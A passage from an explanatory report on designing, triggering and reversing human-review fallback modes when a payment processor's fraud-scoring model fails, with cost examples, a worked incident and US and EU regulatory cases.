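where β is the probability of losing the sale, δ is the probability of losing the customer's future business, and λ is the value of that business as a multiple of the order. Suppose β is 50%, δ is 10%, λ is 3 and α is 1.5. Wrongly declining an €80 order then costs €64, and approving a fraudulent one costs €120.

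This can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. With the same values, an analyst who reviews 100 orders and wrongly declines five worth €20 each is 95% accurate and costs the company €80. An analyst whose only mistake in 100 orders is approving a fraudulent one worth €2,000 is 99% accurate and costs the company €3,000.

Reviewer errors narrow the range of payments worth reviewing. With a perfect reviewer, review was worthwhile under the earlier cost rule for payments with a 5% to 80% chance of fraud. If the processor's analysts were only as accurate as those in PixSim, that range would shrink to about 9% to 31%. Above about 31%, declining would be cheaper, even though some declines would be wrong. The PixSim figures are assumptions about another payment system, so the processor needs to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before it trusts either range.

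Results from payment review don't carry over to identity checks, because comparing a selfie with a passport portrait requires different skills. An identity service can test its reviewers by secretly adding documents to their queue that it already knows are genuine or forged. The test should include synthetic faces, since an image that fools the software may fool a person too.

### Should reviewers see a score that the company distrusts?

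Analysts who follow a faulty score defeat the purpose of the takeover. In the FiFAR tests, one simulated team relied heavily on the model's score. When cases were assigned at random, its errors cost about 10% more than the standard team's, although both teams were built to have similar overall error rates. This is probably because analysts who make the same mistakes as the model can't correct them. The tests show how much automation bias would add to the cost of errors, but not how common the bias is among real analysts.

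People can overrule a wrong score. In two studies cited by Alves and colleagues, people corrected some of a model's errors (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), and experts compensated for a model's mistakes but took less initiative (Levy and colleagues, 2021).

Whether it is safe to show reviewers the model's score depends on the fault. If the model update is suspect, the company should hide the score, along with any explanation or red warning based on it. If the score is sound but one input is missing for some payments, reviewers can still use the score for the others. Hiding the score may slow reviews, and if each took eight minutes instead of six, the processor's team would clear 1,050 payments a day instead of 1,400. As a compromise, the company can show the score only after a reviewer has recorded a first decision, and check how often reviewers then change their decisions.

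### Which cases should come first?

When a team can't review every case, it should start with those where review would save the most money or prevent the most harm. Reviewers should look for large frauds if the system approves unreviewed payments by default, and for honest customers whom a refusal would hurt badly if it declines them. The cases below are invented, and their savings apply only if the reviewer decides correctly.

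| Case | Chance of fraud | Default and deadline | Expected cost of default | Review time | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,200 laptop order | 20% | Approve tomorrow | €240 | 10 minutes | €24 |
| Application for a wage account | 10% | Refuse in two days | €360 | 15 minutes | €24 |
| €150 gift card | 40% | Decline in 30 minutes | €15 | 6 minutes | €2.50 |
| €60 pair of shoes | 10% | Approve this evening | €6 | 6 minutes | €1 |

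If the team has time for all four cases, it should start with the gift card, because the others can wait. But if gift-card orders keep arriving all day, a team that always takes the most urgent case may never reach the laptop or the account application. An overloaded team should first choose the cases with the highest saving per minute, then review them in order of deadline.

*DKFraudNet*, a paper on detecting fraudulent users, proposes comparing such orderings by the smallest share of cases a team has to review to find a given share of the fraud. If the team finds 80% of the fraud in the first 14% of cases under one ordering and in the first 30% under another, the first ordering is more efficient. This measure suits a system that approves unreviewed cases. If the system declines them, the company should instead count the honest customers the team approves, because the system would have declined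 the fraudulent cases anyway.

The model's fraud probabilities may be unreliable during a fallback mode. If so, the company can sort cases by the amount at risk and the harm a refusal would cause, neither of which depends on the model. It can estimate the chance of fraud from past averages for similar customers.

### Information and authority for reviewers

The online retailer's analysts saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the location of the internet address, the browser and device, and the card or account history. In a fallback mode, reviewers also need to know what has failed. If the system has set account ages to zero, the screen should mark them as unknown. Otherwise, even a careful reviewer could make the same mistake as the model. The screen should also show when the hold expires and what will happen then.

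Reviewers need the authority to approve a payment that the model would have declined. If they can only confirm the decline or ask a manager, the payments they want to approve will queue for the manager instead. The company can cap the amount each reviewer may approve, for example at €500 for temporary staff and €5,000 for experienced analysts. Such limits only work if enough experienced people are on duty, and HMRC had too few when it began its main round of child benefit checks.

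Difficult cases can go to a senior analyst, who may do further research or contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues say this is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but far more expensive. Suppose the processor's reviewers escalate 10% of their cases, and each takes another 30 minutes. The average time per case rises from six minutes to nine, and the same 140 hours cover only 933 payments.

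Having two people check every case would halve the processor's capacity, from 1,400 reviews to 700. It would be better to require a second review only for very large payments and refusals with serious consequences, and to repeat a random 5% of the rest. Repeating 5% of all 1,400 reviews would take seven hours, one analyst's full shift. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision, or the two may agree too easily.

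### Contacting the customer

Asking the customer can quickly settle a case that might otherwise take an analyst an hour. The analyst should use contact details that the company had before the suspicious order, since a thief may have entered a new phone number. The analyst should tell the customer that the payment is on hold, how to confirm it and when the hold ends, without accusing them of fraud, especially if a technical fault caused the hold.

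Asking the customer "Did you make this payment?" reveals when a thief has used a stolen card, but not when a scammer has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will truthfully say yes. To detect a scam, the analyst has to ask who requested the money and whether that person told the customer to keep the payment secret or act quickly. These conversations take longer than six minutes, so the company should reserve them for large or irreversible transfers.

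If the customer doesn't answer, the default applies. A merchant can often extend the hold on a shop order before shipping the goods. For Pix, the bank has to decide within the 30 or 60 minutes.

### Fatigue and shift changes

The figure of 1,400 reviews a day assumes that each analyst makes 70 decisions in seven hours without a pause, which nobody can keep up for long. Zeimarani and colleagues sized their standard team so that reviews would take 80% of its time. With the same share of their time spent on reviews, the processor's twenty analysts would clear 1,120 payments a day and have some time for breaks and unusually slow cases.

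Tired reviewers may start to approve or refuse everything. Alves and colleagues note that experts can reach very different decisions on similar cases at different times. The company can check for this by comparing each analyst's approval and error rates early and late in the shift, using the randomly selected cases that a second person also reviews. A sudden change in either rate is a reason to give the analyst a break or a different task, though it may reflect a different mix of payments.

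At the end of a shift, analysts should finish the case in front of them and pass on notes about any others they have started. The next team needs to know which customers have already received a call, which holds will soon expire and whether the fault has changed. If the queue is still growing, the manager should send more cases to step-up or tighten the rules for what enters the queue. Asking analysts to work faster would shorten each review but probably make it less accurate, and accuracy was the reason for using human reviewers.

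## How should the switch be set, tested and reversed?

A payment company should decide in advance what starts each fallback mode, what it changes and who can end it, because staff will have little time to design these rules while the review queue is growing. The table lists four operating states for the imaginary processor, with invented triggers and limits. A would-be decline is a payment that the model scores at 85 or above, whether or not the system then declines it.

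| State | Trigger | Scope | What happens to would-be declines | Loss limit | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No alarm | All payments | The system declines them | €10,000 a day | Head of fraud sets the threshold |
| Restricted | Three times the usual number of would-be declines for ten minutes, or estimated precision below 40% for scores of 85 to 94 (usually 53%) | Affected segment | Decline at 95 or above; otherwise step-up, or hold and review | €10,000 a day | Software starts it; duty manager ends it |
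| Suspended | Estimated precision below 78% for scores of 95 or above (usually 98%), or a known fault in those scores | Affected segment, or all payments if the fault is general | Step-up, or hold and review | €20,000 a day | Duty manager starts and ends it |
| Outage | Half of the last 100 calls to the scoring service fail | Payments without a score | Backup model decides, with its own threshold | €20,000 an hour | Software starts and ends it; duty manager takes over after an hour |

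Hard blocks, such as those on stolen cards, stay on in every state of the switch. The loss limit applies to the estimated cost of errors above a normal day's level. Disputes arrive too late to use in this estimate, but the processor can work out what share of customers are honest from step-up pass rates, as described earlier.

For scores of 85 to 94, step-up would cost about €22,000 a day less than declining, even in normal operation, with the pass rates used earlier. The processor may still prefer to keep it in reserve, because fraudsters who face the same check every day may learn to pass it. If their pass rate rose from 5% to 15%, nearly all the saving would disappear.

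### Scope and loss limits

A fallback mode should cover only the payments that the fault affects, and finding them requires figures for each segment. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud model that, after retraining, wrongly declined 25% of one customer group's legitimate payments, up from 11%. The rate for everyone else fell to 5%. The overall decline rate stayed at about 12.5%, so a trigger based on it would have missed the change.

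For AI agents that deal with customers, Aldridge and Krawciw propose one ceiling on any single action and another on the total over a period. The second is necessary because many small actions can add up to a large loss. The processor could likewise approve payments of up to €500 after a step-up alone, and use the table's loss limits for the total.

Reaching a loss limit has to trigger a specific action. The processor could hold all gift-card orders, and all would-be declines from new customers, until a senior manager decides what to do. Returning to the faulty model would be a poor choice.

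### Who may switch

Software should switch to the fallback automatically when delay would cause serious harm and a mistaken switch would cause little. An outage is one such case, because no manager can choose a backup in 300 milliseconds.

Restriction usually qualifies too. Suppose would-be declines in one segment jump from 100 to 600 an hour, and the processor can ask 86% of these customers for a step-up and review the rest. A fault and an attack could both cause such a jump:

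- If a fault has caused it and 520 of the 600 customers are honest, step-up and review cost about €8,900 an hour less than declining everyone.
- If an attack has caused it and 580 are fraudsters, step-up and review cost about €2,500 an hour more.

The automatic switch therefore saves money on average if faults cause more than about 22% of such alarms. Continuing to decline scores of 95 or above limits the damage if the alarm was caused by an attack.

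A person should approve a full suspension, a wider scope, a higher loss limit and any return to normal after a fault, because these decisions depend on the cause, which the software usually can't identify. The plan also needs deputies and time limits. If the duty manager doesn't respond within 15 minutes, the system could call a deputy, and after another 15 minutes without a response it could suspend declines in the affected segment.

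In November 2016, criminals took £2.26 million from Tesco Bank's customers over 48 hours. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA fines Tesco Bank for failing to prevent cyber attack* (2018), the bank's financial crime operations team took 21 hours to contact the fraud strategy team, and nobody did anything to stop the attack in the meantime.

### Why the return needs a stricter test

If a fallback mode starts and ends at the same threshold, small random changes can switch it on and off repeatedly. Suppose the processor estimates decline precision every hour for scores of 85 to 94. The third column uses a single threshold of 40%. In the last column, the processor restricts declines when precision falls below 40% and returns to normal only after two consecutive readings above 50%.

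| Hour | Estimated precision | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 39% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 3 | 42% | Normal | Restricted |
| 4 | 38% | Restricted | Restricted |
| 5 | 41% | Normal | Restricted |
| 6 | 52% | Normal | Restricted |
| 7 | 54% | Normal | Normal |

The single threshold causes four switches and the separate thresholds only two. If true precision stayed at exactly 40%, each new reading would be as likely to fall above the single threshold as below it, and the system would switch about twelve times a day. A customer might be declined at noon, asked to complete a step-up check at one and declined again at two.

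A trigger can also cancel itself if the processor counts actual declines. The restricted state reduces them, so the alarm clears, the system returns to normal and declines rise sharply again. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving the restricted state may not prevent this. The processor has to count the transactions that the system would have declined in its normal state, because switching states doesn't change that count.

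Control engineers face a similar problem in deciding when to switch a machine to a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), an unverified high-performance controller runs the machine while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. The module often switches before the machine reaches its safety limit, with a margin based on how fast the machine's condition can change and how often the module checks it.

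The processor can set its alarms in the same way. If an attack could cost €13,000 an hour and the duty manager needs half an hour to act, the alarm must sound when losses reach €13,500 to keep them within a €20,000 limit.

For the way back, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a stricter condition,

V ≤ αc,

where V measures how far the machine is from its stable state, c is the edge of the safe region and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the high-performance controller regains control only once V has fallen to half the limit. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a dwell time, the minimum period the machine needs to stabilise under one controller before it switches to another. Without it, repeated switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable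 on its own.

These methods come with proofs because engineers can describe a machine's motion with equations. Nobody has such equations for how fraudsters behave, so the processor can use the same design, but without the guarantee that the proofs provide.

### One incident, hour by hour

About a quarter of the processor's payments come from shopping apps. The fraud system normally marks 100 of these payments an hour for decline, and 80 of those are fraudulent. One morning, a data supplier releases an update that makes familiar phones look new.

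| Time | State of app payments | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Normal | Would-be declines rise to 600 an hour; all of the extra 500 are honest |
| 10:10 | Restricted | The alarm goes off, and the software limits declines to scores of 95 or above |
| 11:00 | Suspended | The duty manager stops all model declines for app payments |
| 13:00 | Suspended | The supplier withdraws the update |
| 15:00 | Restricted | After two hours of normal readings, the manager restores declines at 95 or above |
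| 17:00 | Normal for 10% of customers | The system again declines at 85 or above for a random tenth of app customers |
| 09:00 | Normal | The manager restores normal operation for everyone |

At 10:00, decline precision across all the processor's payments is still 36%, above the 20% break-even, but among app payments it has fallen to 13%. The rise in would-be declines triggers the restriction, although the processor can't tell from that rise whether it faces a fault or an attack.

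The step-up results point to a fault rather than an attack. Before the fault, about 36% of app customers with scores of 85 to 94 would have passed a step-up. By 11:00, 67% are passing, which implies that about 95% of the customers in this score band are honest. In an attack, the pass rate would have fallen towards 5%, the rate at which fraudsters pass. Engineers then find that the share of new phones jumped at exactly 10:00, when the supplier released its update.

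The fault has also pushed about 100 honest customers an hour above a score of 95. Precision above that score has fallen to 37%. Step-up is cheaper than declining when precision is below 78%, so the manager suspends the remaining declines.

From 11:00, 84 payments an hour go to review because the customers can't complete a step-up. The eight analysts on shift can clear 80 an hour, so the queue grows by four an hour. The processor hides the model's score from the analysts because the fault has distorted it. If no app customer could use a step-up, the queue would grow by 520 an hour, and the manager would have to choose a default for most of the payments.

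After the repair, there is little reason to rush back to automatic declines. Step-up and review now cost about €43 an hour more than normal declines. If the manager returned to normal while the fault was still there, the processor would lose about €8,900 an hour compared with staying suspended. Waiting a whole day would therefore cost about as much as seven minutes of returning too early. The trial on 10% of customers would cut the loss from a mistaken return to about €890 an hour.

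From 10:00 to 15:00, errors and reviews on app payments cost about €16,000. If the processor had kept declining until the repair, the total would have been about €40,000. These figures assume that reviewers are always right and that fraudsters don't react to the weaker checks.

### Customers declined and payments approved during the fault

Ending the fallback mode doesn't help customers whose payments the processor has already declined. Between 10:00 and 11:00, it declined 233 app payments. When it scores them again with the correct phone data, about 167 fall below the threshold. The processor should tell the merchants which payments these are, so they can invite the customers to try again. It shouldn't resubmit the payments itself, because some customers will have paid another way.

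After wrong declines, the processor also has to correct its counts of failed attempts, its block list and the training data for its next model. Several failed attempts can make an honest customer look like somebody testing stolen cards, which would raise the fraud score of the customer's next payment.

About 370 honest customers gave up on the step-up or failed it, more than twice as many as the system declined outright. The processor should include them in the same repair, because counting only declines would underestimate the harm.

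The processor should also recheck payments it approved while declines were off. Rescoring identifies about 72 payments that passed a step-up but that the repaired model would have declined, and roughly 15 of these are fraudulent. Reviewing all 72 costs about €360 and could prevent nearly €1,500 of fraud if the merchants haven't shipped the goods yet.

This kind of later correction works best when the company knows its customers. CNN's *Banking glitch allows customers to withdraw money they don't have* (2023) reports that an outage at Bank of Ireland in August 2023 let people transfer up to €1,000 to a digital account and withdraw it in cash, even without enough money in their accounts. The bank warned that it would debit the sums afterwards, which a processor can't do to a stranger who used a stolen card.

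### Attackers who want the weaker mode

If a fallback mode is easier to pass than the normal check, fraudsters will try to trigger it. Suppose the processor suspends model declines for all payments, and fraudsters respond by sending ten times their usual number of payments that the model would have declined. Even at a 5% pass rate, about 143 frauds an hour pass the step-up, at a cost of €14,300. Another 480 or so payments an hour go to a review team that can handle 80. If the processor approves payments when their holds expire, the unreviewed ones add nearly €39,000 an hour in losses. During an attack, it should therefore refuse high-scoring payments whose holds expire.

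Criminals have exploited fallbacks in card payments since card companies introduced chip cards. When a terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back to the magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy. Many of these failures are accidental, but criminals also caused them so that they could use counterfeit cards.

Card issuers at first tended to approve fallback payments because most were genuine, according to PaymentsJournal's *Is It Time to Decline Fallback*. Attempts in the UK and Canada to refuse them all didn't last because issuers found that many were legitimate (ICBA's *You Don't Have to Fall Short with Fall Back* (2016)). The card-services company TMG put the fraudulent share at 10% in *New! Fraud Navigator Targets Fallback Fraud with Speed and Precision*. With that share and the imaginary processor's costs, refusing 1,000 fallback payments would cost €22,500, and approving them would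 cost €10,000.

A route that handles few payments can still carry much of the fraud. In the United States in 2017, fallback made up less than 2% of purchase authorisations but more than 20% of counterfeit fraud, according to Digital Transactions' *Fallback Fraud Falls as Card Issuers Ramp Up Their Monitoring*. By the second quarter of 2018, fallback's share of counterfeit fraud had fallen to 11.5%. Issuers had begun to check the amount, the number of payments in a given period and earlier fallback use on the same account.

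Declines of fallback payments fell by 20% over the year, so the issuers apparently didn't achieve the improvement by refusing more customers. The figures come from a consultancy's survey of 34 institutions and don't show how much of the improvement was due to the new limits. Fallback payments also became 12.6% less common, perhaps because merchants had fixed their terminals.

As chips and terminals became more reliable, refusing fallback blocked fewer genuine payments. From October 2017, Canadian issuers had to decline it for domestic Visa chip cards, and merchants were to ask for another form of payment (Visa's *No Fallback*). In 2020, Visa blocked it in Brazil, where fraudsters were exploiting it, but only for cards issued in the United States and Canada. Nearly all Brazilian terminals could read chips by then, so a genuine fallback was unlikely, according to Visa's *Fallback Blocking for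 Transactions From U.S or Canada-Issued Cards in Brazil* (2020).

Counterfeit card fraud continued in the United States after chips were introduced. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit debit-card fraud was 0.09% of the value of in-person payments in 2015 and about the same in 2021. She names fallback and terminals without chip readers as routes for counterfeit cards, but her data don't separate the two.

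### Safeguards for the weaker mode

Caps on amount and frequency limit what a fraudster can gain. While automatic declines are suspended, the processor might allow three step-up attempts per card per day and send any payment above €500 to review. It should also count attempts by device and delivery address, since a fraudster can easily switch cards.

The caps also have to work during the failure. In the Bank of Ireland outage, some customers exceeded their normal limits, and reported balances didn't change after a withdrawal, according to The Boston Globe's *Free cash in Ireland, at least for a moment* (2023). The processor should therefore keep its running totals in a system that doesn't depend on the one that might fail.

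Missing or poor-quality data must never lead to an easier check. If a payment without device data avoids the automatic decline and is then checked only by a text message to a phone number the customer has just entered, fraudsters will block the device data. The replacement should be at least as hard for a fraudster to pass as the check it replaces, for example a confirmation in the bank's app. Similarly, a blurred passport photo sent to an identity service may justify another attempt or a video call, but not fewer checks.

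An alarm on the share of payments that use fallback can reveal both faults and abuse. According to guidance quoted in CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025), card networks regard a magnetic-stripe fallback rate above 2% at a merchant as a sign of a problem, possibly a badly configured terminal. If every terminal falls back every time, Visa's *Managing Fallback Transactions* suggests that the chip software has not been enabled. For small merchants, the alarm also needs a minimum count, because one fallback in 40 payments exceeds 2%.

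Fraudsters could also try to trigger the fallback by sending many suspicious payments. The processor can make this harder by requiring the rise to appear among long-standing customers and at several merchants. If the step-up pass rate falls sharply during the fallback, the manager can restore declines for payments that both the main model and the backup would refuse.

The processor also shouldn't reveal in error messages which mode it is in. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that fraudsters can test any score they can see or infer from decisions. They recommend triggers based on signals that outsiders never receive, such as how far a payment lies from the training data. These signals have the limits described earlier.

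### Drills, injected faults and records

A written fallback plan may not work when somebody needs it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post about human control of AI systems, contrasts fallback that exists only in slide decks with real fallback, which has explicit triggers, people who know they can shut the system down, and a procedure that staff have practised.

If the processor ran a drill by suspending all model declines for an hour on an ordinary day, step-up and review would cost only about €180 more than normal declines. The drill should start with a small share of customers, in case the step-up doesn't work.

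Deliberately introducing a fault tests both the triggers and the staff. The processor can feed a copy of live traffic into a test system, mark half of the familiar phones as new and measure how long the alarm takes to go off. Other drills could call the duty manager at night, disconnect one data supplier, or simulate an attack that looks like a fault. Staff also need to practise restoring automatic declines and finding customers who were wrongly declined.

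Emergency rules need a test before they go live. During the Tesco Bank attack, the fraud strategy team wrote a rule to block certain transactions from Brazil but entered the euro's currency code instead of Brazil's country code, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Tesco Personal Finance plc* (2018). The rule did nothing, and the team didn't monitor it. Running it on an hour of recorded payments would have shown that it blocked none of them. The regulator fined the bank £16.4 million and said response plans should be "well-rehearsed".

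A drill also has to match the real system. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved to a new computer platform with two data centres, which were meant to keep key systems running if one failed. The bank tested only one. After the launch, configuration errors across the two centres caused failed sessions in its app and online banking, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the PRA, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks. The PRA found that staff had agreed to the reduced test informally and had neither documented nor escalated the decision.

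TSB couldn't easily go back to its old platform once it had moved the data. The failure led to a wave of fraud attempts (Tech Monitor, citing the FCA). The bank didn't resume normal operations until December 2018 and paid customers £32.7 million in compensation (Retail Banker International).

For every payment, the company should record the operating state, the model version, the score, the action and the reason for it. For every switch, it should record the trigger, the person who approved it and the evidence they saw. IBM recommends keeping similar logs, including reviewers' actions, where nobody can alter them. The processor could identify the 72 approved payments that needed rechecking only because its log included the operating state.

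### Published plans and the choice of thresholds

Published guidance describes what a fallback plan should contain but mostly leaves the numbers to each company. Under AI risk guidelines that Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued on 7 October 2026, a financial institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside AI service if it can't reduce the service's risk to an acceptable level (The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). In the 2025 draft, MAS also expected early-warning triggers and the ability to deactivate systems (Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*). In an industry handbook, a consortium led by MAS asks for a contingency plan before each use of AI begins (Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive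 AI risk management handbook*).

The operator Trustly has published the order of its backup models, described earlier. Polleti and colleagues say redirecting payments is trivial once staff have declared a data provider unhealthy, but they don't say what reading should lead staff to declare it. IBM advises companies to define rollback criteria in advance and to track how often they use a fallback, but it doesn't give numbers either.

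Simulations can show how an alarm threshold trades false alarms against late or missed detection. In a test on synthetic data by Aldridge and Krawciw, an alarm went off when a reading fell k standard deviations below its usual level. Raising k from 3 to 4 increased the average delay from 18 to 35 batches of 1,000 transactions, and at 5 the alarm missed one change in five. They chose 3 because they judged an undetected discriminatory model to be worse than a few more false alarms.

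They also recommend resetting the trigger often, because fraud rings adapt within days or weeks. But if a model deteriorates slowly and the processor keeps resetting "normal" to last week's level, the trigger may never go off. The processor should therefore keep a fixed lower limit, such as the break-even precision, that no reset can change.

A company can calculate the break-even precision and the 78% limit for step-up from costs and pass rates it can measure. The tripling of would-be declines, the ten-minute wait and the two hours of normal readings before a return are judgements, which the processor can improve by recording whether each alarm came from a fault, an attack or chance. After 50 alarms, it would know roughly whether faults cause more than 22% of them, the level that justifies an automatic restriction.

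## What do law and supervisors require?

US and European law sets no maximum rate of false declines, so a company has to choose most of its own triggers. But US regulators have punished banks that froze accounts based on a fraud filter, and European data protection law gives some refused customers a right to a human decision. One EU payment rule contains an error-rate trigger, with conditions for starting and ending the fallback, but it measures missed fraud.

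### Wells Fargo froze whole accounts over one deposit

In December 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) penalised Wells Fargo for several practices, including account freezes. Its *Consent Order* (2022) describes an automated system that flagged accounts with a suspicious deposit. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze the whole flagged account and any others the customer had at the bank. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

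The freezes affected more than a million customers, who were due over $160 million in compensation, generally at least $150 each. Wells Fargo also paid a $1.7 billion penalty, but this covered car loans, mortgages and fees as well, so the share for the freezes is unknown.

In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter". The order specifies that the system picked out accounts "for employee review" and that the bank based its belief that a deposit was fraudulent "largely" on the system. Having employees in the process evidently didn't protect the bank. The order gives no error rate for the filter, and the CFPB objected mainly to what the bank did after an alert.

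The CFPB applied the US legal test for an unfair practice, which has three conditions:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

This test counts the customer's losses, which a company's own cost calculation may leave out. As an invented example, suppose a wrong freeze costs a bank €25 and its customer another €400, and a missed fraud costs €100. The break-even precision is 20% on the bank's costs alone, but 81% with the customer's loss included.

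The order required Wells Fargo to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, when this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. It allowed the bank to block all transactions on an account when that was reasonable and appropriate. A fallback mode can follow the same principle by holding only the doubtful payment and leaving the customer's other money available.

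The order no longer applies. Wells Fargo (2025) announced the order's termination on 28 January 2025, and it would otherwise have expired in December 2025. The CFPB based it on the general ban on unfair practices, which doesn't depend on the order.

### Bank of America let a filter reject fraud claims

Bank of America's case is closer to auto-decline because a filter made the decision without a human. The bank ran prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. If a thief used a card, the cardholder could file a claim to get the money back. Until September 2020, the bank's investigation could include comparing the transaction's location with the cardholder's home, checking cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder.

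After claims surged that summer, Bank of America switched to an automated filter with three indicators. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) with the bank, it automatically rejected any claim that met at least one indicator and generally froze the cardholder's account too. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

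Between September 2020 and June 2021, the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims in this way. Some people couldn't reach their benefits for months, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The CFPB didn't publish the total number of claims the filter rejected, so the filter's precision is unknown.

In California, the bank generally told cardholders to get a freeze lifted by proving their identity to the state's employment agency, which was already overloaded. The agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank hadn't told the agency about the filter before switching it on.

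In March 2021, Bank of America replaced the freezes with blocks that customers could lift by proving their identity, the equivalent of a step-up in payments. But it kept rejecting claims based on the filter's result until June.

The bank also ran the filter on old claims and reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had investigated and told customers were permanent. The CFPB called this abusive, which is a separate violation from unfairness. A company that rechecks old decisions after a fault should therefore be careful about reversing those made in the customer's favour, especially if its only new evidence is a score.

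The order barred the bank from rejecting these claims, or freezing these accounts, "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter". It also required the bank to consider all relevant information, let Californian cardholders try to verify their identity at a branch, and assess the risk of future surges in volume. The ban on automated action against accounts mentions only freezes, so it doesn't expressly prohibit an automatic block that the customer can quickly lift.

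Bank of America paid $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2022) also ordered compensation and better risk management. Both banks settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying its findings.

The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Reg Report, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026). Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, confirms that this was the order on benefit cards. The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early, as it did with an order against U.S. Bank over similar cards after that bank had paid its penalty and compensated customers (CFPB, 2025). The CFPB's case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, listed no termination in late June 2026.

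### A default in the customer's favour

US law also sets a default for claims that a bank can't investigate in time. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate an unauthorised transfer. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten days. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days in some cases, such as debit-card purchases in shops.

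A bank whose claims filter fails can therefore gain time for human review by temporarily crediting customers with the disputed money. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 claims a day and can investigate only 600. After ten business days, it has a backlog of 4,000. If it credits the oldest claims as they approach the deadline, it can bring in more reviewers without rejecting anyone automatically. The bank loses money if a claim is false and the customer has already spent the credit, so this is only a temporary solution.

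It does the opposite of the bank's filter, which issued rejections when there were too few reviewers. Under Brazil's limit on holds, described earlier, the customer's instruction is also followed when time runs out, but in that case the money may go to a criminal.

### Europe's fraud-rate trigger

EU law requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The customer has to provide at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a confirmation on a registered phone. The technical standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), allow a payment provider to skip this for payments that a real-time risk analysis rates as low risk. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the provider can do so only if the analysis finds none of six specified warning factors, which include an abnormal location and signs of malware.

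The provider's fraud rate must also stay within limits that depend on the largest payment it wants to exempt:

| Largest exempt payment | Limit for card payments | Limit for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, measured over a rolling quarter. It includes payments that went through strong authentication as well as exempt ones.

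Article 20 works as a switch with four steps:

1. If the rate exceeds the limit, the provider immediately reports this to its supervisor and describes how it will bring the rate down.
2. If the rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider immediately stops using the exemption for that type and size of payment.
3. It can't use the exemption again until the rate has been at or below the limit for one quarter.
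4. Before resuming, it notifies the supervisor and provides evidence that it complies again.

The UK's version, in *Chapter III Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, contains the same duties to report "immediately" and stop using the exemption.

Suppose a bank exempts card payments of up to €250, and its fraud rates over five quarters are 0.07%, 0.05%, 0.07%, 0.08% and 0.06%. It has to report the first quarter, but it keeps the exemption because the rate falls back in the second. After the fourth quarter, it has to stop exempting payments between €100 and €250, but it can still exempt smaller ones because 0.08% is within their limit of 0.13%. The fifth quarter's rate is exactly at the 0.06% limit for the larger payments, so the bank can exempt them again after notifying its supervisor.

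Article 20 differs from the switch proposed for the imaginary processor, where the return test is stricter than the entry test. It uses the same limit in both directions, and a provider loses the exemption after two bad quarters but regains it after only one acceptable quarter. Using quarterly figures prevents rapid switching but makes the rule far too slow to catch a faulty update. The rule changes how much proof customers must give, so it triggers step-ups rather than declines.

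The rate also doesn't count false declines, so a bank can lower it while refusing more honest customers. For example, a bank that approves €100 million of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €70,000 are fraudulent, has a rate of 0.07%, above the €250 limit. If it then starts declining the riskiest €5 million, which contain €20,000 of fraud, its rate falls to about 0.053% and it complies, but it also refuses €4.98 million of legitimate purchases.

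If the legal limit on fraud is the only limit, the team responsible for keeping the exemption has a reason to decline too many transactions. A company therefore also needs its own limit on wrong declines.

### The new payment regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of the EU's current payment rules. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that EU member states adopted their position in the Council in late October 2026. The European Parliament's economic committee then approved its recommendations, and a full Parliament vote was provisionally set for 14 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If it is published in the first quarter of 2027, most fraud rules will start between November 2028 and January 2029.

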